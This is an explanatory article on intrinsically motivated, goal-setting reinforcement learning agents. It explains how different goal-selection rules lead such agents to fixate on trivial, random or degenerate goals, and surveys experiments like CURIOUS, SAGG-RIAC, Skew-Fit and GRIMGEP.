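# When Agents That Set Their Own Goals Fixate on Trivial, Uncontrollable or Degenerate Ones

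## Agents that choose their own goals, and three ways the choice goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Normally an engineer writes the reward and so fixes the task. An autotelic agent instead generates, selects and pursues its own goals, and computes its own reward for reaching them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such systems, proposed the adjective, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end).

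Agents that set their own goals are attractive because they could learn many tasks without a hand-written reward function for each one. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) points out that a robot meant to learn throughout its life should eventually manage thousands of tasks, and that writing all those functions by hand would be daunting. An agent that sets its own goals still needs a selection rule, the formula or procedure that decides which goal it practises next. A poor rule can keep the agent busy indefinitely without teaching it anything.

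### The loop, and why success alone is a bad guide

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description paired with an achievement function, which tests whether the agent has reached the goal. The description might be target coordinates for a block, an image the camera should show, or a sentence like "grow any blue object". For the block, the achievement function might return 1 if the block ends up within a centimetre of the target and 0 otherwise. An agent's goal space is the set of all goals it can set itself.

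Each turn of the loop starts with the agent observing its situation and the selection rule drawing a goal. The agent then acts, with the goal as an extra input to its policy (the function that turns situations into actions), and stores what happened. The achievement function scores the outcome. Finally, the agent updates its policy to make success at this goal more likely, and updates the records that the selection rule uses. In more ambitious designs, it also revises its goal descriptions and achievement function.

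*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) describes a wheeled robot that can push a ball and whose goals are displacements of that ball. The robot might try to push the ball to the right, push it to the left by mistake, and fail. The attempt still has some value, because the robot now has a record of how to push the ball left and can use it when that becomes the goal. The goal space can also contain impossible goals. The ball can only move inside a 10 by 10 square, but nothing in the description of a goal stops the robot from choosing a displacement of (100, 100). An engineer can often supply a goal space without knowing which parts of it are reachable, and the agent doesn't know at the start either.

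A selection rule trained on the same reward as the policy learns to favour goals the agent can already reach. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for missing it, and let p be the success rate, the share of recent attempts at a goal that succeeded. The expected reward for choosing a goal is then p, so the best possible choice is a goal with p = 1. If the agent reaches one goal 98 times in 100 and another 60 times in 100, each attempt at the harder goal earns 0.38 less on average. The selection rule therefore drops the harder goal, and the agent never gets better at it. If the goal space includes something like "stay where you are", the agent can choose that every time and get a perfect score. This behaviour is optimal under the stated objective, so it isn't a sign of a bug.

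Designers therefore use two separate rewards. In the architecture that Forestier and colleagues describe, the agent computes one reward for how well it did at the goal, which trains the policy, and another for having chosen that goal, which trains the selection rule. The second reward might be novelty, or the agent's recent improvement on similar goals. This removes the incentive to keep choosing easy goals, but designers now have to find a formula for the second reward that leads the agent to choose good ones.

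### The noisy TV

The best-known failure of such a formula is older than most work on self-chosen goals. It comes from agents that have no goals and whose reward is based on prediction. Colas and colleagues call these agents knowledge-based, in contrast to competence-based agents, which are rewarded for mastering goals.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pairs a controller with a world model, a module that learns to predict the next observation from the current observation and the controller's action. In an earlier design, Schmidhuber had rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction was wrong. The controller was supposed to seek out situations the model predicted badly, then get "bored" and move on as the model learned and the reward faded. This fails in a partly random world, because the model keeps making errors about the random parts however long it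 trains. The controller keeps getting rewarded there, so it fixates on whatever is inherently unpredictable.

His fix was to reward expected improvement instead of error. A second module estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are, and the controller's reward is the change in that estimate. Random events produce many errors but cause no lasting change in the estimate. Schmidhuber reports that, in a two-dimensional world with 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, the model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The experiment supports the fix, but it did not compare the new design with the error-seeking one, so it does not measure how much random events hurt the error-seeking design.

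*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) retells the 1991 paper's argument and adds a television, with an agent stuck in front of a screen of white noise. It describes the effect of the fix this way: "Both the totally predictable and the fundamentally unpredictable will get boring."

Oudeyer and colleagues argued that a robot that seeks out prediction error might learn to drive fast into a wall. The bounce is deterministic, but to predict it the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall, which it does not have. The noisy-TV problem therefore doesn't require randomness, because such a learner also gets stuck on anything that is too complex for it or depends on variables it can't observe.

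They also built a small simulation that combines random, easy and learnable situations. A robot emits sounds, and the pitch determines what a toy does. The toy moves at random, jumps to the robot (easy to predict), or stops, in which case its distance from the robot depends on the robot's wheel speeds (harder to predict, but learnable). When rewarded for progress, the robot explored everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the easy sounds and later on the harder learnable ones. It rarely bothered with the random toy. Over 100 runs, it learned the harder part about 2.6 times faster than with random exploration.

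Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built the noisy TV from the thought experiment. They had first trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. In three quarters of the Atari games, the better of two main variants collected more game points than an agent acting at random, although it never received the points as reward. The researchers saw no noisy-TV effect in the games, so they put a television in a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the last room, and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the reward every time. With it, they learned drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached the reward if the run was long enough. This result is somewhat milder than the "irresistible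 attraction" usually attributed to the noisy TV, but these agents also had a real reward to find, which an agent driven only by curiosity would not.

Later work mostly tries to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world and does not shrink. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists both as sources of prediction error, along with models too limited for their task and optimisation that fails to find the best predictor. It notes that a coin flip would attract an agent rewarded for prediction error, just as white noise does. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) subtracts an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from this reward. In its grid-world tests, one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with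 random numbers. This greatly reduced the number of states that an agent with the ordinary reward visited, but hardly affected an agent with the corrected one. The separation is hard in general, and Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe robust exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem. Most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data before they filter noise reliably, and the agent wastes its early exploration in the meantime.

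### When the noise becomes a goal

An agent in front of Burda's noisy television stays because watching earns it reward, whereas an autotelic agent gets stuck trying to reproduce the noise.

Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, studied agents whose goals are pictures. Such an agent stores the images it has seen, draws one as a goal, and tries to bring the world back to a state that looks like it. A novelty rule, which favours goals resembling rarely seen outcomes, is sensible because otherwise most goals would show the area around the starting position. But if the room has a screen that shows random pictures, the rule favours those pictures because each is unlike anything in the store. When the agent tries to reproduce one by switching on the screen, it gets a different picture and fails. The new picture is then stored as another rare image, which the rule also favours,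 so each failure adds goals that the agent is likely to choose and fail to reach.

Suppose an agent repeatedly tosses a row of twenty coins and records each pattern. The coins can land in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, so the agent will almost never see the same one twice. Nearly every recorded pattern therefore has a count of one and looks as novel as a recorded outcome can. If the agent chooses one of them as a goal, its chance of reproducing it on the next toss is about one in a million.

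This version of the trap is hard to screen out with obvious checks. Restricting goals to outcomes that have actually occurred excludes the ball displacement of (100, 100) but not the random picture, because the agent has seen it. Checking whether the agent has any influence over the television doesn't exclude the picture either, because the agent can turn the screen on. Hou and colleagues separate state noise, where the television is already running, from action-triggered noise, where the agent presses the button itself. In the triggered case, the agent controls whether a picture appears but not which one. Correcting a curiosity bonus for irreducible error doesn't help much, because the agent isn't collecting a bonus for watching. The check needs to measure whether practice raises the agent's chance of getting the particular picture it has chosen as its goal.

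Such goals do more than waste time. Kovač and colleagues report that agents drawn to them also suffer catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills a neural network had already acquired, because the attempts that would have kept those skills fresh went to the screen. A failed attempt at one random picture also teaches the agent nothing, so these goals lack the benefit that Forestier and colleagues describe, in which a failed attempt at one goal teaches something about others. For example, an agent that fails to push a ball right can learn about pushing balls left.

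### Trivial, uncontrollable, degenerate

Goals can waste an agent's practice in three ways, and it is useful to have a name for each.

A trivial goal is one the agent already reaches almost every time, so more practice changes little. An agent rewarded only for success will keep practising it indefinitely.

A goal is uncontrollable if nothing the agent can learn to do affects its outcome. It may never come about, like the (100, 100) displacement, or only by luck, like a coin toss or a picture on a random screen. Researchers call parts of the environment that produce such goals distractors. Forestier and colleagues put several around a real robot. Some were objects that stayed out of reach, and two were objects that moved at random, which they compare to a cat and a dog playing together.

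A degenerate goal satisfies the selection rule's formula but teaches the agent nothing, even though the agent may be able to reach it. Oudeyer and colleagues describe an early case, in which a rule rewards a robot whenever its average prediction error falls over time. Suppose the robot is trying to grip an object, which it predicts badly, and then switches to something it predicts well. Its average error drops because of the switch, and the formula counts the drop as progress. Such rewards can exceed those for getting better at either activity, so the robot learns to keep switching. Their remedy was to compare errors only within the same kind of situation. The other two traps depend on the agent or its world, but degeneracy depends on the rule, so under a different formula the agent may have no reason to choose the same goal.

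### Six selection rules on four goals

Selection rules differ in what they measure, and a small example brings out the consequences. Suppose an agent has four goals.

An agent has mastered goal A, with a success rate of 0.98. Goal B is to call a fair coin before it lands, so the success rate will always be 0.5. Goal C is impossible, so the success rate is 0. The agent is still learning goal D. Its success rate on D rose from 0.4 in the first half of the recent practice window to 0.6 in the second, averaging 0.5. Goal D is the only one worth much practice.

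The simplest rule is uniform sampling, which gives each goal the same chance of being chosen. The agent spends three quarters of its time on A, B and C, and it would waste far more of its time in a larger goal space full of impossible goals.

A novelty rule scores a goal by how rarely its outcome has occurred, for example as 1/N, where N is the number of times it has occurred. One of the agents that Kovač and colleagues tested applied a rule of this kind to coarse versions of its images. Another used 1/q, where q is the probability that a learned model of past images assigns to the goal. Neither formula includes the success rate, so suppose that A's outcome has occurred 400 times, B's and D's 100 times each, and C's never.

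An intermediate-difficulty rule gives priority to goals that the learner reaches only some of the time. The usual formula is p(1−p), where p is the learner's success rate on a goal. Many papers call this score "learnability". It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at p = 0.5. A variant used in work on language models that write their own exercises scores a goal 1−p if the learner has at least one success and one failure on it, and zero otherwise. This gives the highest scores to the hardest goals that the learner has reached at least once.

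Learning progress measures how much an agent's success rate on a goal has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the earlier and later halves of its recent attempts, signed learning progress is p₂ − p₁. Absolute learning progress is |p₂ − p₁|, which also counts a fall in performance. Kovač and colleagues compute absolute learning progress as the distance between the averages of the two halves of a goal region's history.

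With exact success rates, the scores come out as follows.

| Selection rule | Formula | A: mastered | B: coin | C: impossible | D: being learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | same for all | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Novelty | 1/N | 0.0025 | 0.01 | never observed | 0.01 |
| Intermediate difficulty | p(1−p) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hardest partly solved | 1−p if 0 < p < 1, else 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
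| Signed learning progress | p₂ − p₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Absolute learning progress | \|p₂ − p₁\| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The novelty rule steers the agent away from A for the wrong reason, which is that A's outcome is common. Its effect on C depends on where goals come from. An agent that draws goals only from recorded outcomes never considers C, but if it can invent goals, C has the lowest count of all and ranks first. The single coin poses no special problem under this rule because its outcomes soon become familiar. The row of twenty coins would dominate the agent's choices because its outcomes stay unfamiliar for much longer.

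The formula p(1−p) handles A and C as intended but gives B and D the same score, 0.25. For an event that either happens or doesn't, p(1−p) is the variance, so the formula measures how uncertain the next result is, and that uncertainty is highest for a fair coin. If the agent divides its practice in proportion to the scores, B and D get 48 percent each. As the agent improves at everything else, it spends more of its time calling coins. Once its success rate on D reaches 0.98, D's score falls to 0.02, and B, still at 0.25, gets 86 percent of the practice.

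The 1−p variant has the same problem, but worse, because it gives higher scores to goals that are less likely to succeed. Guessing the roll of a ten-sided die has p = 0.1 and scores 0.9, well above any goal the agent has half learned. Under p(1−p), the die would score only 0.09.

Colas and colleagues note in their survey that a goal can seem to be of intermediate difficulty because the agent hasn't mastered it yet, or because the environment sometimes makes it impossible, in which case there is nothing to learn. An agent can't tell these cases apart from a single success rate. One solution is to measure regret, the gap between the best achievable return and what the learner gets. Regret is zero for the coin, since nobody can beat 0.5, but someone has to know the best achievable return to calculate it. The other solution is to measure change over time, as learning progress does. This works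 perfectly on exact success rates, where only D gets a nonzero score.

The sign of progress matters once agents forget. If A drops from 0.98 to 0.70 while the agent works on other goals, its signed progress is −0.28, so an agent that picks the goal with the highest signed progress will not choose it. A's absolute progress is 0.28, which is higher than D's, so an agent that uses absolute progress will practice A again. This is the main reason most of the systems in the survey use the absolute value.

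### What learning progress costs in data

An agent estimates its success rate by counting successes over a limited number of attempts, so the estimate is noisy, and the difference between two estimates is noisier still. Forestier and colleagues illustrate learning progress with five imaginary learning curves. One is for an unlearnable problem with random outcomes, such as predicting dice, and they describe its estimated progress as "noisy but low", though how low depends on the number of attempts.

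With 10 attempts at the coin in each half of the window, the agent might call 6 correctly in the first half and 4 in the second, which gives an absolute progress of 0.2 although nothing has changed. Chance alone produces an average absolute progress of 0.18. For D, whose success rate really has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, the average is 0.24. In a single comparison, the coin scores strictly higher than D about 30 percent of the time and ties with it nearly a fifth of the time. With 100 attempts in each half, the coin's average falls to 0.06 and D's to 0.20, and the coin scores higher only about 4 percent of the time.

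If a goal's success rate p is not changing and each half of the record has n attempts, the absolute progress expected from chance is about 2√(p(1−p)/(πn)). This noise shrinks only with the square root of n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. Because of the p(1−p) term, it is also greatest for the goals that an intermediate-difficulty rule overrates. On a short record, absolute learning progress is therefore partly biased toward the same goals as the rule it was supposed to improve on.

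If the agent divides its practice in proportion to these average scores, the coin gets 39 percent of it with 10 attempts per half and 21 percent with 100, compared with 48 percent under p(1−p). That is a real improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem. Once D is mastered too, only noise remains in the scores, and the coin again gets well over half of the practice. More data won't change that, because all the scores shrink together. Little is lost while these four are the only goals, but the agent would do better to treat scores small enough to be due to chance as zero, or to spend the time looking for new goals.

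Signed progress has an advantage here because the coin's ups and downs cancel, so its average progress is zero for any n. Taking the absolute value lets the agent notice when a skill decays, but it also turns fluctuations in both directions into a positive score. Some systems in the survey by Colas and colleagues multiply absolute progress by one minus the success rate, so that the agent favours goals it is still bad at. This removes almost all the noise from A, but it doesn't separate B from D, which have the same average success rate and so get the same factor.

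Prediction-based agents have the same difficulty. Schmidhuber's version of learning progress compared the error just before and just after a single experience. Oudeyer and colleagues objected to this partly because it leaves the measure exposed to chance, and they averaged the errors over a window of recent examples instead. Hou and colleagues prove a related result. Their agent's reward is the error its previous model would be *expected* to make in a situation, which a second network learns to estimate, minus the error its current model actually makes. Under some simplifying assumptions, chiefly that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, this reward is positive whenever the agent gains information. If a single sample replaces the expected past error, the reward can be negative even while the model is learning.

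Averaging has drawbacks too. The figures above assume that D gains 0.2 between the two halves whether the halves hold 10 attempts or 100, which makes the short window look better than it is. If D needs 100 attempts to gain that much, the true difference between two neighbouring halves of 10 is only 0.02, and D's score is practically identical to the coin's. A long window needs 200 attempts at each goal, which is a lot for a physical robot, and the progress may be over by the time the agent has measured it. The alternative is to pool attempts across similar goals, so that ten related goals with 10 attempts each supply the 100. Several of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey do this by computing progress for groups of goals, such as all the goals that concern one object. This works as long as the goals in a group are learnable or unlearnable together. If a group mixes a few coins with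 real skills, the coins get the group's average score too.

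## A simulated robot arm offered objects it cannot move

The standard demonstration that learning progress keeps an agent away from uncontrollable goals uses a simulated robot arm. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019) put the arm in front of a table with two cubes it could move and others it couldn't, and let the agent choose what to practise. Their system, also named CURIOUS, sorts goals into modules, each a goal space with its own achievement function. The agent measures learning progress for each module rather than each goal.

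### The modules and the bandit

The arm can learn four of the modules. In Reach, it moves its gripper to a point in space. In Push, it slides the first cube to a spot on the table, and in Pick and Place it puts that cube at a point in three dimensions. In Stack, it sets the first cube on the second. The gripper must also end up some distance from the target, so holding one cube above the other doesn't count. The distracting modules are additional Push tasks with cubes that the agent can observe but not reach, and that move at random.

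In a tenth of its episodes, the agent tests itself. It picks a module at random, attempts a goal without the random variation it normally adds to its actions, and records whether it succeeds. Its competence at a module is its success rate over the last 300 tests, and its learning progress is the difference between that rate and the rate over the previous 300. Because the tests cover every module, the agent can detect changes in skills it has stopped practising.

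A multi-armed bandit then chooses what to practise. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines and has to find out which one pays best. Here the machines are modules and the payout is absolute learning progress, |LP|. With N modules, the probability of choosing module i is

P(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ|LPⱼ|

where ε, the share of purely random choices, is 0.4. Suppose there are eleven modules and only Push is improving. Push then gets 64 percent of the practice and each of the other ten gets 3.6 percent. Within the chosen module, the agent draws a goal uniformly. It uses the same probabilities to decide which module to study when it trains on stored experience, since a recording of an attempt to push a cube can also teach it something about reaching.

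### Zero, four and seven distractors

Colas and colleagues compared CURIOUS with an otherwise identical agent that chose modules at random. They expected the random agent's learning speed to be proportional to the fraction of modules that were achievable. With four distractors, it should learn at half speed, and with seven, at 4/11 (36 percent) of full speed.

CURIOUS can't recover all of that, because it still sometimes picks distractors when it chooses at random. If the agent measures no progress on the distractors, the formula gives the following shares of ordinary practice for the four achievable modules.

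| Distracting modules | Random choice | CURIOUS at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 7 | 36% | 75% |

The advantage should therefore grow with the number of distractors, and it did over ten runs per condition. Colas and colleagues report learning curves with significance tests, but no speed-up factor to compare with these ratios. The direction of the effect is clear, though, and they scored the agents only on achievable goals, so CURIOUS could not raise its score by attempting impossible ones.

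The distractors in this experiment were relatively easy to ignore because the agent's success rate on them stayed near zero. If success on a module were instead as random as a coin flip, the module would show an average absolute progress of about 0.03 by chance, even with 300 tests in each window. The agent would then choose that module most often once it had nothing left to learn.

### An agent that draws its own regions

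The researchers behind CURIOUS defined its modules by hand and gave each distractor its own module. An older system, SAGG-RIAC, had to find the boundary between possible and impossible goals on its own. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) introduced the system, which divides one continuous goal space into regions. In the paper's main simulation, a goal was a position in the plane for the tip of a 15-joint arm, and the arm could reach less than a ninth of the available positions.

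The agent scores each attempt by how much of the distance to the goal remains at the end. A region's interest is the absolute difference between the total scores of the earlier and later halves of its recent attempts, divided by the number of attempts. Once a region has 50 goals, the agent tries several random splits and keeps the one that best separates high interest from low, favouring parts of similar size. It draws 70 percent of its goals from a region chosen with probability proportional to its interest, and 20 percent from the whole space. For the remaining 10 percent, it picks an interesting region and chooses a goal near its worst attempt there.

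Baranes and Oudeyer chose the absolute value of the change in competence with events such as a broken body part in mind, but in one run it misdirected the agent for a while. The agent's first divisions of the goal space were crude and left slivers of reachable space at the edges of large unreachable regions. The agent had already mastered the slivers, so these regions started with a high average competence. As more goals fell in the unreachable part, the average dropped, the formula counted the drop as interest, and the agent set itself almost only impossible goals. Finer divisions eventually separated the reachable space from the unreachable, and the agent spent most of the run on goals it could reach. Oudeyer and colleagues had described this kind of degenerate choice in 2007.

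The method also does poorly when the goal space is too large. Over 15 runs per condition, it learned well in a goal space about 100 times the size of the reachable area, where an agent choosing goals at random wasted most of its time. In spaces 400 and 900 times as large as the reachable area, it did worse than an agent making random movements with no goals. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still had to give the robot at least rough limits.

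### Before the first success, and after the last improvement

Learning progress doesn't distinguish an impossible goal from a possible one that the agent has never reached. Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues (2019), in *Control What You Can*, dealt with this by adding prediction error as an early signal. Their agent moves around an arena with a tool, a heavy object that only the tool can shift, an object that moves at random, and an object that responds in only half of the attempts. The agent learns to predict what happens next, so if it accidentally bumps into the tool and moves it, its prediction of the tool's position is wrong. An unusually large jump in error counts as a surprise, and the bandit's reward for a task is the absolute learning progress on that task, plus 0.1 if the attempt contained a surprise.

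Rewarding prediction error can lead to the noisy-TV problem. To guard against this, a jump must be large relative to the same object's history, so the threshold is higher for an object that always moves unpredictably.

The agent first concentrated on moving itself, then on the tool and the half-responsive object, and after about 3.5 million steps on the heavy object. Without the surprise signal, it learned only to move itself. This is weaker evidence about how to choose goals than it seems, because surprise also trained the part of the system that proposes intermediate steps, such as going to the tool before trying to move it. Blaes and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to that part. When they kept surprise but had the agent choose tasks uniformly rather than by progress, it still learned the hard tasks, but more slowly.

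The half-responsive object adds an element of chance, like a coin toss, that the CURIOUS experiment lacked. Once progress on the other tasks levelled off, the agent gave this object most of its attention because its success rate on that object kept fluctuating.

This happens because the agent computes a success rate from its last ten attempts at a task and treats the change from one attempt to the next as progress. Each new result replaces the oldest of the ten, so the rate moves by 0.1 if the two differ and otherwise stays the same. For a task with a constant success rate p, the average absolute change is therefore 2p(1−p)/10, which is 0.05 for the half-responsive object and 0.004 for a task with p = 0.98. When nothing is improving and nothing surprises the agent, its learning-progress rule becomes the intermediate-difficulty rule, p(1−p). The bandit averages its rewards over time, but this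 doesn't help because it takes absolute values first.

### Could forgetting and relearning go on forever?

Absolute progress was meant to bring the agent back to skills it was losing, and decent evidence suggests that it does. In one CURIOUS run, competence at Pick and Place fell after about 80,000 episodes, absolute progress on that task rose, and the agent practised it more. One run proves little, so Colas and colleagues also induced a failure by shifting the perceived position of one cube by 0.05 units, the whole margin of error allowed for a push. CURIOUS regained 95 percent of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while random choice took 78,000.

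A rule that rewards an agent for both losing a skill and regaining it could in principle keep the agent alternating between skills without improving overall. Suppose two skills compete for space in one network, so that practising either one raises its success rate from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the other's from 0.9 to 0.6. Both skills then show an absolute progress of 0.3 each time the agent switches between them, but the average success rate never rises above 0.75.

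Whether the swings continue depends on how fast the agent notices them. If its measurements are up to date, an agent guided by absolute progress practises the falling skill as much as the rising one, and this mix should damp the swings. If the measurements are old, the agent keeps practising the first skill long after the second has started to decay. CURIOUS could have this problem, since its window of 300 tests per module spans about 12,000 episodes with four modules and 33,000 with eleven. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the delay makes the agent persist with modules it has already mastered.

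Researchers have seen such cycles when only improvements counted as progress. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent at OpenAI to fetch any of 107 items in the game Minecraft. Under the improvement-only rule, the agent would get slightly better at fetching a surface item such as a sapling, practise it more, and improve at other surface items because it spent more time above ground. Meanwhile it forgot how to fetch underground items, and this decline did not count. It began to rediscover them after 1,000 to 2,000 training updates. The cycles did not appear with absolute progress, which counts declines as well as improvements. With that rule, the agent learned to fetch 82 items at least 5 percent of the time, compared with a peak of 79 for the improvement-only rule and about 70 for uniform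 sampling with the same exploration bonus. Kanitscheider and colleagues plotted only one run for each method because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though they found little variation between runs.

The closest thing to an endless cycle comes from an experiment in which the researchers, rather than a progress rule, switched the tasks. Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a small grid world with obstacles until they succeeded 80 percent of the time, then switched them to an empty grid until success on the first task fell to 10 percent, and repeated this. Forgetting slowed with each repetition in six of ten runs but stayed regular in the other four, with no sign of dying out. A network can evidently keep forgetting in the way an endless cycle requires.

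Scheler, Niehues and Klink (2023), in *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning*, raise a milder complaint. A score can jump when the agent applies an old skill to a new task or returns to a task after a long gap, and absolute progress then rewards it for repeating what it already knows. Their variant, which discounts changes among low scores, matched the original's final performance in three environments and reached it sooner in two. None of these experiments showed absolute progress keeping an agent in a permanent cycle, but none varied the size of the network, and a permanent cycle seems most likely when the network is too small for all the agent's skills.

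### Impossible goals never quite go away

An agent can't permanently drop a goal after repeated failures, because Stack looks as unachievable as a distractor until the arm can handle a cube. All these systems therefore keep sampling goals that show no progress. This takes up a limited share of practice, at most 40 percent in CURIOUS, however many distractors there are. But the time needed to notice a newly learnable goal grows without limit as distractors are added. If only four of 400 modules were achievable, each module would get one self-test in about 4,000 episodes, and a window of 300 tests would take 1.2 million episodes to fill. With eight modules, the agent that chose at random needed only about 250,000 episodes to learn everything achievable.

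Defining the modules by hand keeps that number small and separates the distractors from the real skills. Colas and colleagues call these modules scaffolding and expect a fully autonomous agent to build its own. Quick tests suggested that CURIOUS could handle at least ten achievable modules, but the researchers expected it to fail with many more.

### What has held up since

These robot experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but later work has confirmed their main result in larger and less regular goal spaces. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) replaced the rectangular regions of SAGG-RIAC with overlapping clusters fitted to recent absolute progress, a method called ALP-GMM. They trained simulated walkers on obstacle courses and raised the maximum obstacle height, which made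 more of the courses impossible. The older region-splitting method got detectably worse after the first increase (p = 0.02), but ALP-GMM did not (p = 0.71). Failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there was none, but ALP-GMM also performed best in both enlarged spaces.

*TeachMyAgent* (2021), a benchmark, also reported recovery from forgetting. Experimenters reset the learner during training so that it had to start over, and ALP-GMM soon brought it back to its earlier level. GoalGAN, which generates goals of intermediate difficulty, never recovered, probably because it kept using a store of goals that had suited the learner before the reset.

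Researchers have been less satisfied with progress as the only signal. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) reports that progress-based rules do clearly worse than a method that also considers how well the learner has mastered each task, although that method requires the designer to supply more structure in advance. *MAGELLAN* (2025), which predicts progress for goals written in language, still describes progress-based selection as particularly robust and identifies the difficulty as estimating progress over large goal spaces.

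In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show that choosing the task with the most expected progress is the best decision if every task matters equally, training on one task doesn't affect performance on the others, and training doesn't change how much the learner can gain later. The robot arm violates the last two conditions because it must learn to control its gripper before it can push objects, so even an exact measure of progress on Reach would leave out most of that task's value.

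They also point out that past progress can't be used to rank tasks the learner has never succeeded at. Where Blaes and colleagues used surprise, Pappalardo and colleagues ask a language model, before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others and what the learner should be able to do before attempting each one. On 256 goals in the survival game Craftax, this helped most when the aim was to master one particular goal. It helped even with some goals on which selection by progress alone had made little or no headway. Across the full set of goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as subroutines.

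## Agents with image goals and a screen of random pictures

The CURIOUS agent received the cubes' positions as numbers, and its designers had sorted its goals into modules by hand. An agent that sees only camera images has neither. It can't invent goals by choosing pixel values, because almost every array of pixels is static that no camera would ever record. It also has no built-in way to tell whether two images show the same situation.

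### How an image becomes a goal

The agent therefore takes its goals from images it has already seen. To compare images, it uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to compress each image into a code, a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. The closer the code of the agent's final view is to the code of the goal, the higher the agent's reward. This comparison serves as the achievement function, so the agent gets no reward for matching details that the code leaves out.

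Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, give rare images more weight, so that the agent doesn't keep choosing views of its starting area. If q(s) is the probability that the VAE assigns to an image s, the weight of that image is

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0.

At α = 0, every stored image has the same weight. At α = −1, the weight is 1/q(s), which fully compensates for how common an image is. The agent trains the VAE on the reweighted images, practises, stores what it sees and repeats. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals then approach a uniform distribution over all the states the environment can produce, even if the agent doesn't know them in advance. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has some chance of ending up in any state and that the states it reaches are at least as varied as its goals.

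Skew-Fit works well when nothing in view is random. A real robot arm using it learned to open a door from camera images alone, with near-perfect success after five and a half hours. The same system without the reweighting only began to open the door after five hours.

Kovač and colleagues also tested a simpler sampler. It shrinks each image to 3 by 3 pixels, rounds each of the three colour channels to one of four levels, and counts how often each result has occurred. It then weights each image by that count raised to the power α.

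### How ten pictures outweigh ninety

Suppose an agent has stored 100 images. Ninety of them show three views of a room, 30 images each, and the other ten each show a different picture on a screen. With α = −1, each room image has a weight of 1/30 and each screen image has a weight of 1, so the totals are 3 for the room and 10 for the screen. The agent therefore chooses 10/13, or 77 percent, of its goals from the screen, compared with 10 percent under uniform sampling. The screen's share falls to 59 percent at α = −0.75 and 21 percent at α = −0.25.

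The screen's share also grows as the agent practises. The three room views keep a total weight of 3 however often the agent sees them, whereas every new screen picture adds 1. If 77 of the next 100 attempts each store a new picture, the screen's share rises to 87/90, or 97 percent. Shrinking the images doesn't prevent this. Even nine pixels with 64 possible colours each can form about 18 quadrillion combinations, more than enough for random photographs to look different.

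The objective that Pong and colleagues start from would actually give no credit for these goals. It is the mutual information between the goal G and the final state S,

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(G) is high when goals are diverse. H(G | S) is the uncertainty that remains about which goal the agent was pursuing once we know where it ended up. If the agent chooses equally among ten screen pictures, H(G) is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. But the picture that appears at the end reveals nothing about the one it wanted, so H(G | S) is also 3.3 bits and the difference is zero.

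Skew-Fit loses this protection because its goal sampler increases H(G) while its policy separately tries to reduce H(G | S), and the sampler gets no information about whether the policy is succeeding. The convergence proof doesn't restore the protection, because every random picture is a state the environment can produce. Under a uniform distribution over such states, most goals would be to reproduce pictures on the screen.

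### Choosing a cluster before choosing an image

Kovač and colleagues' remedy, GRIMGEP, keeps the novelty rule but restricts the images it applies to. Each time the agent needs a goal, it first sorts its stored images into clusters. To do this, it passes them through most of YOLOv3, an object detector pretrained on labelled photographs, compresses the resulting features, and fits overlapping Gaussian clusters to them. Ideally, images of the same objects end up together, with the clock in one cluster and the lit screen in another.

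The agent then computes absolute learning progress for each cluster from its record of attempted goals and final views. It rescores old attempts with the current VAE every time, because otherwise a change in how the VAE encodes images could be mistaken for a change in skill.

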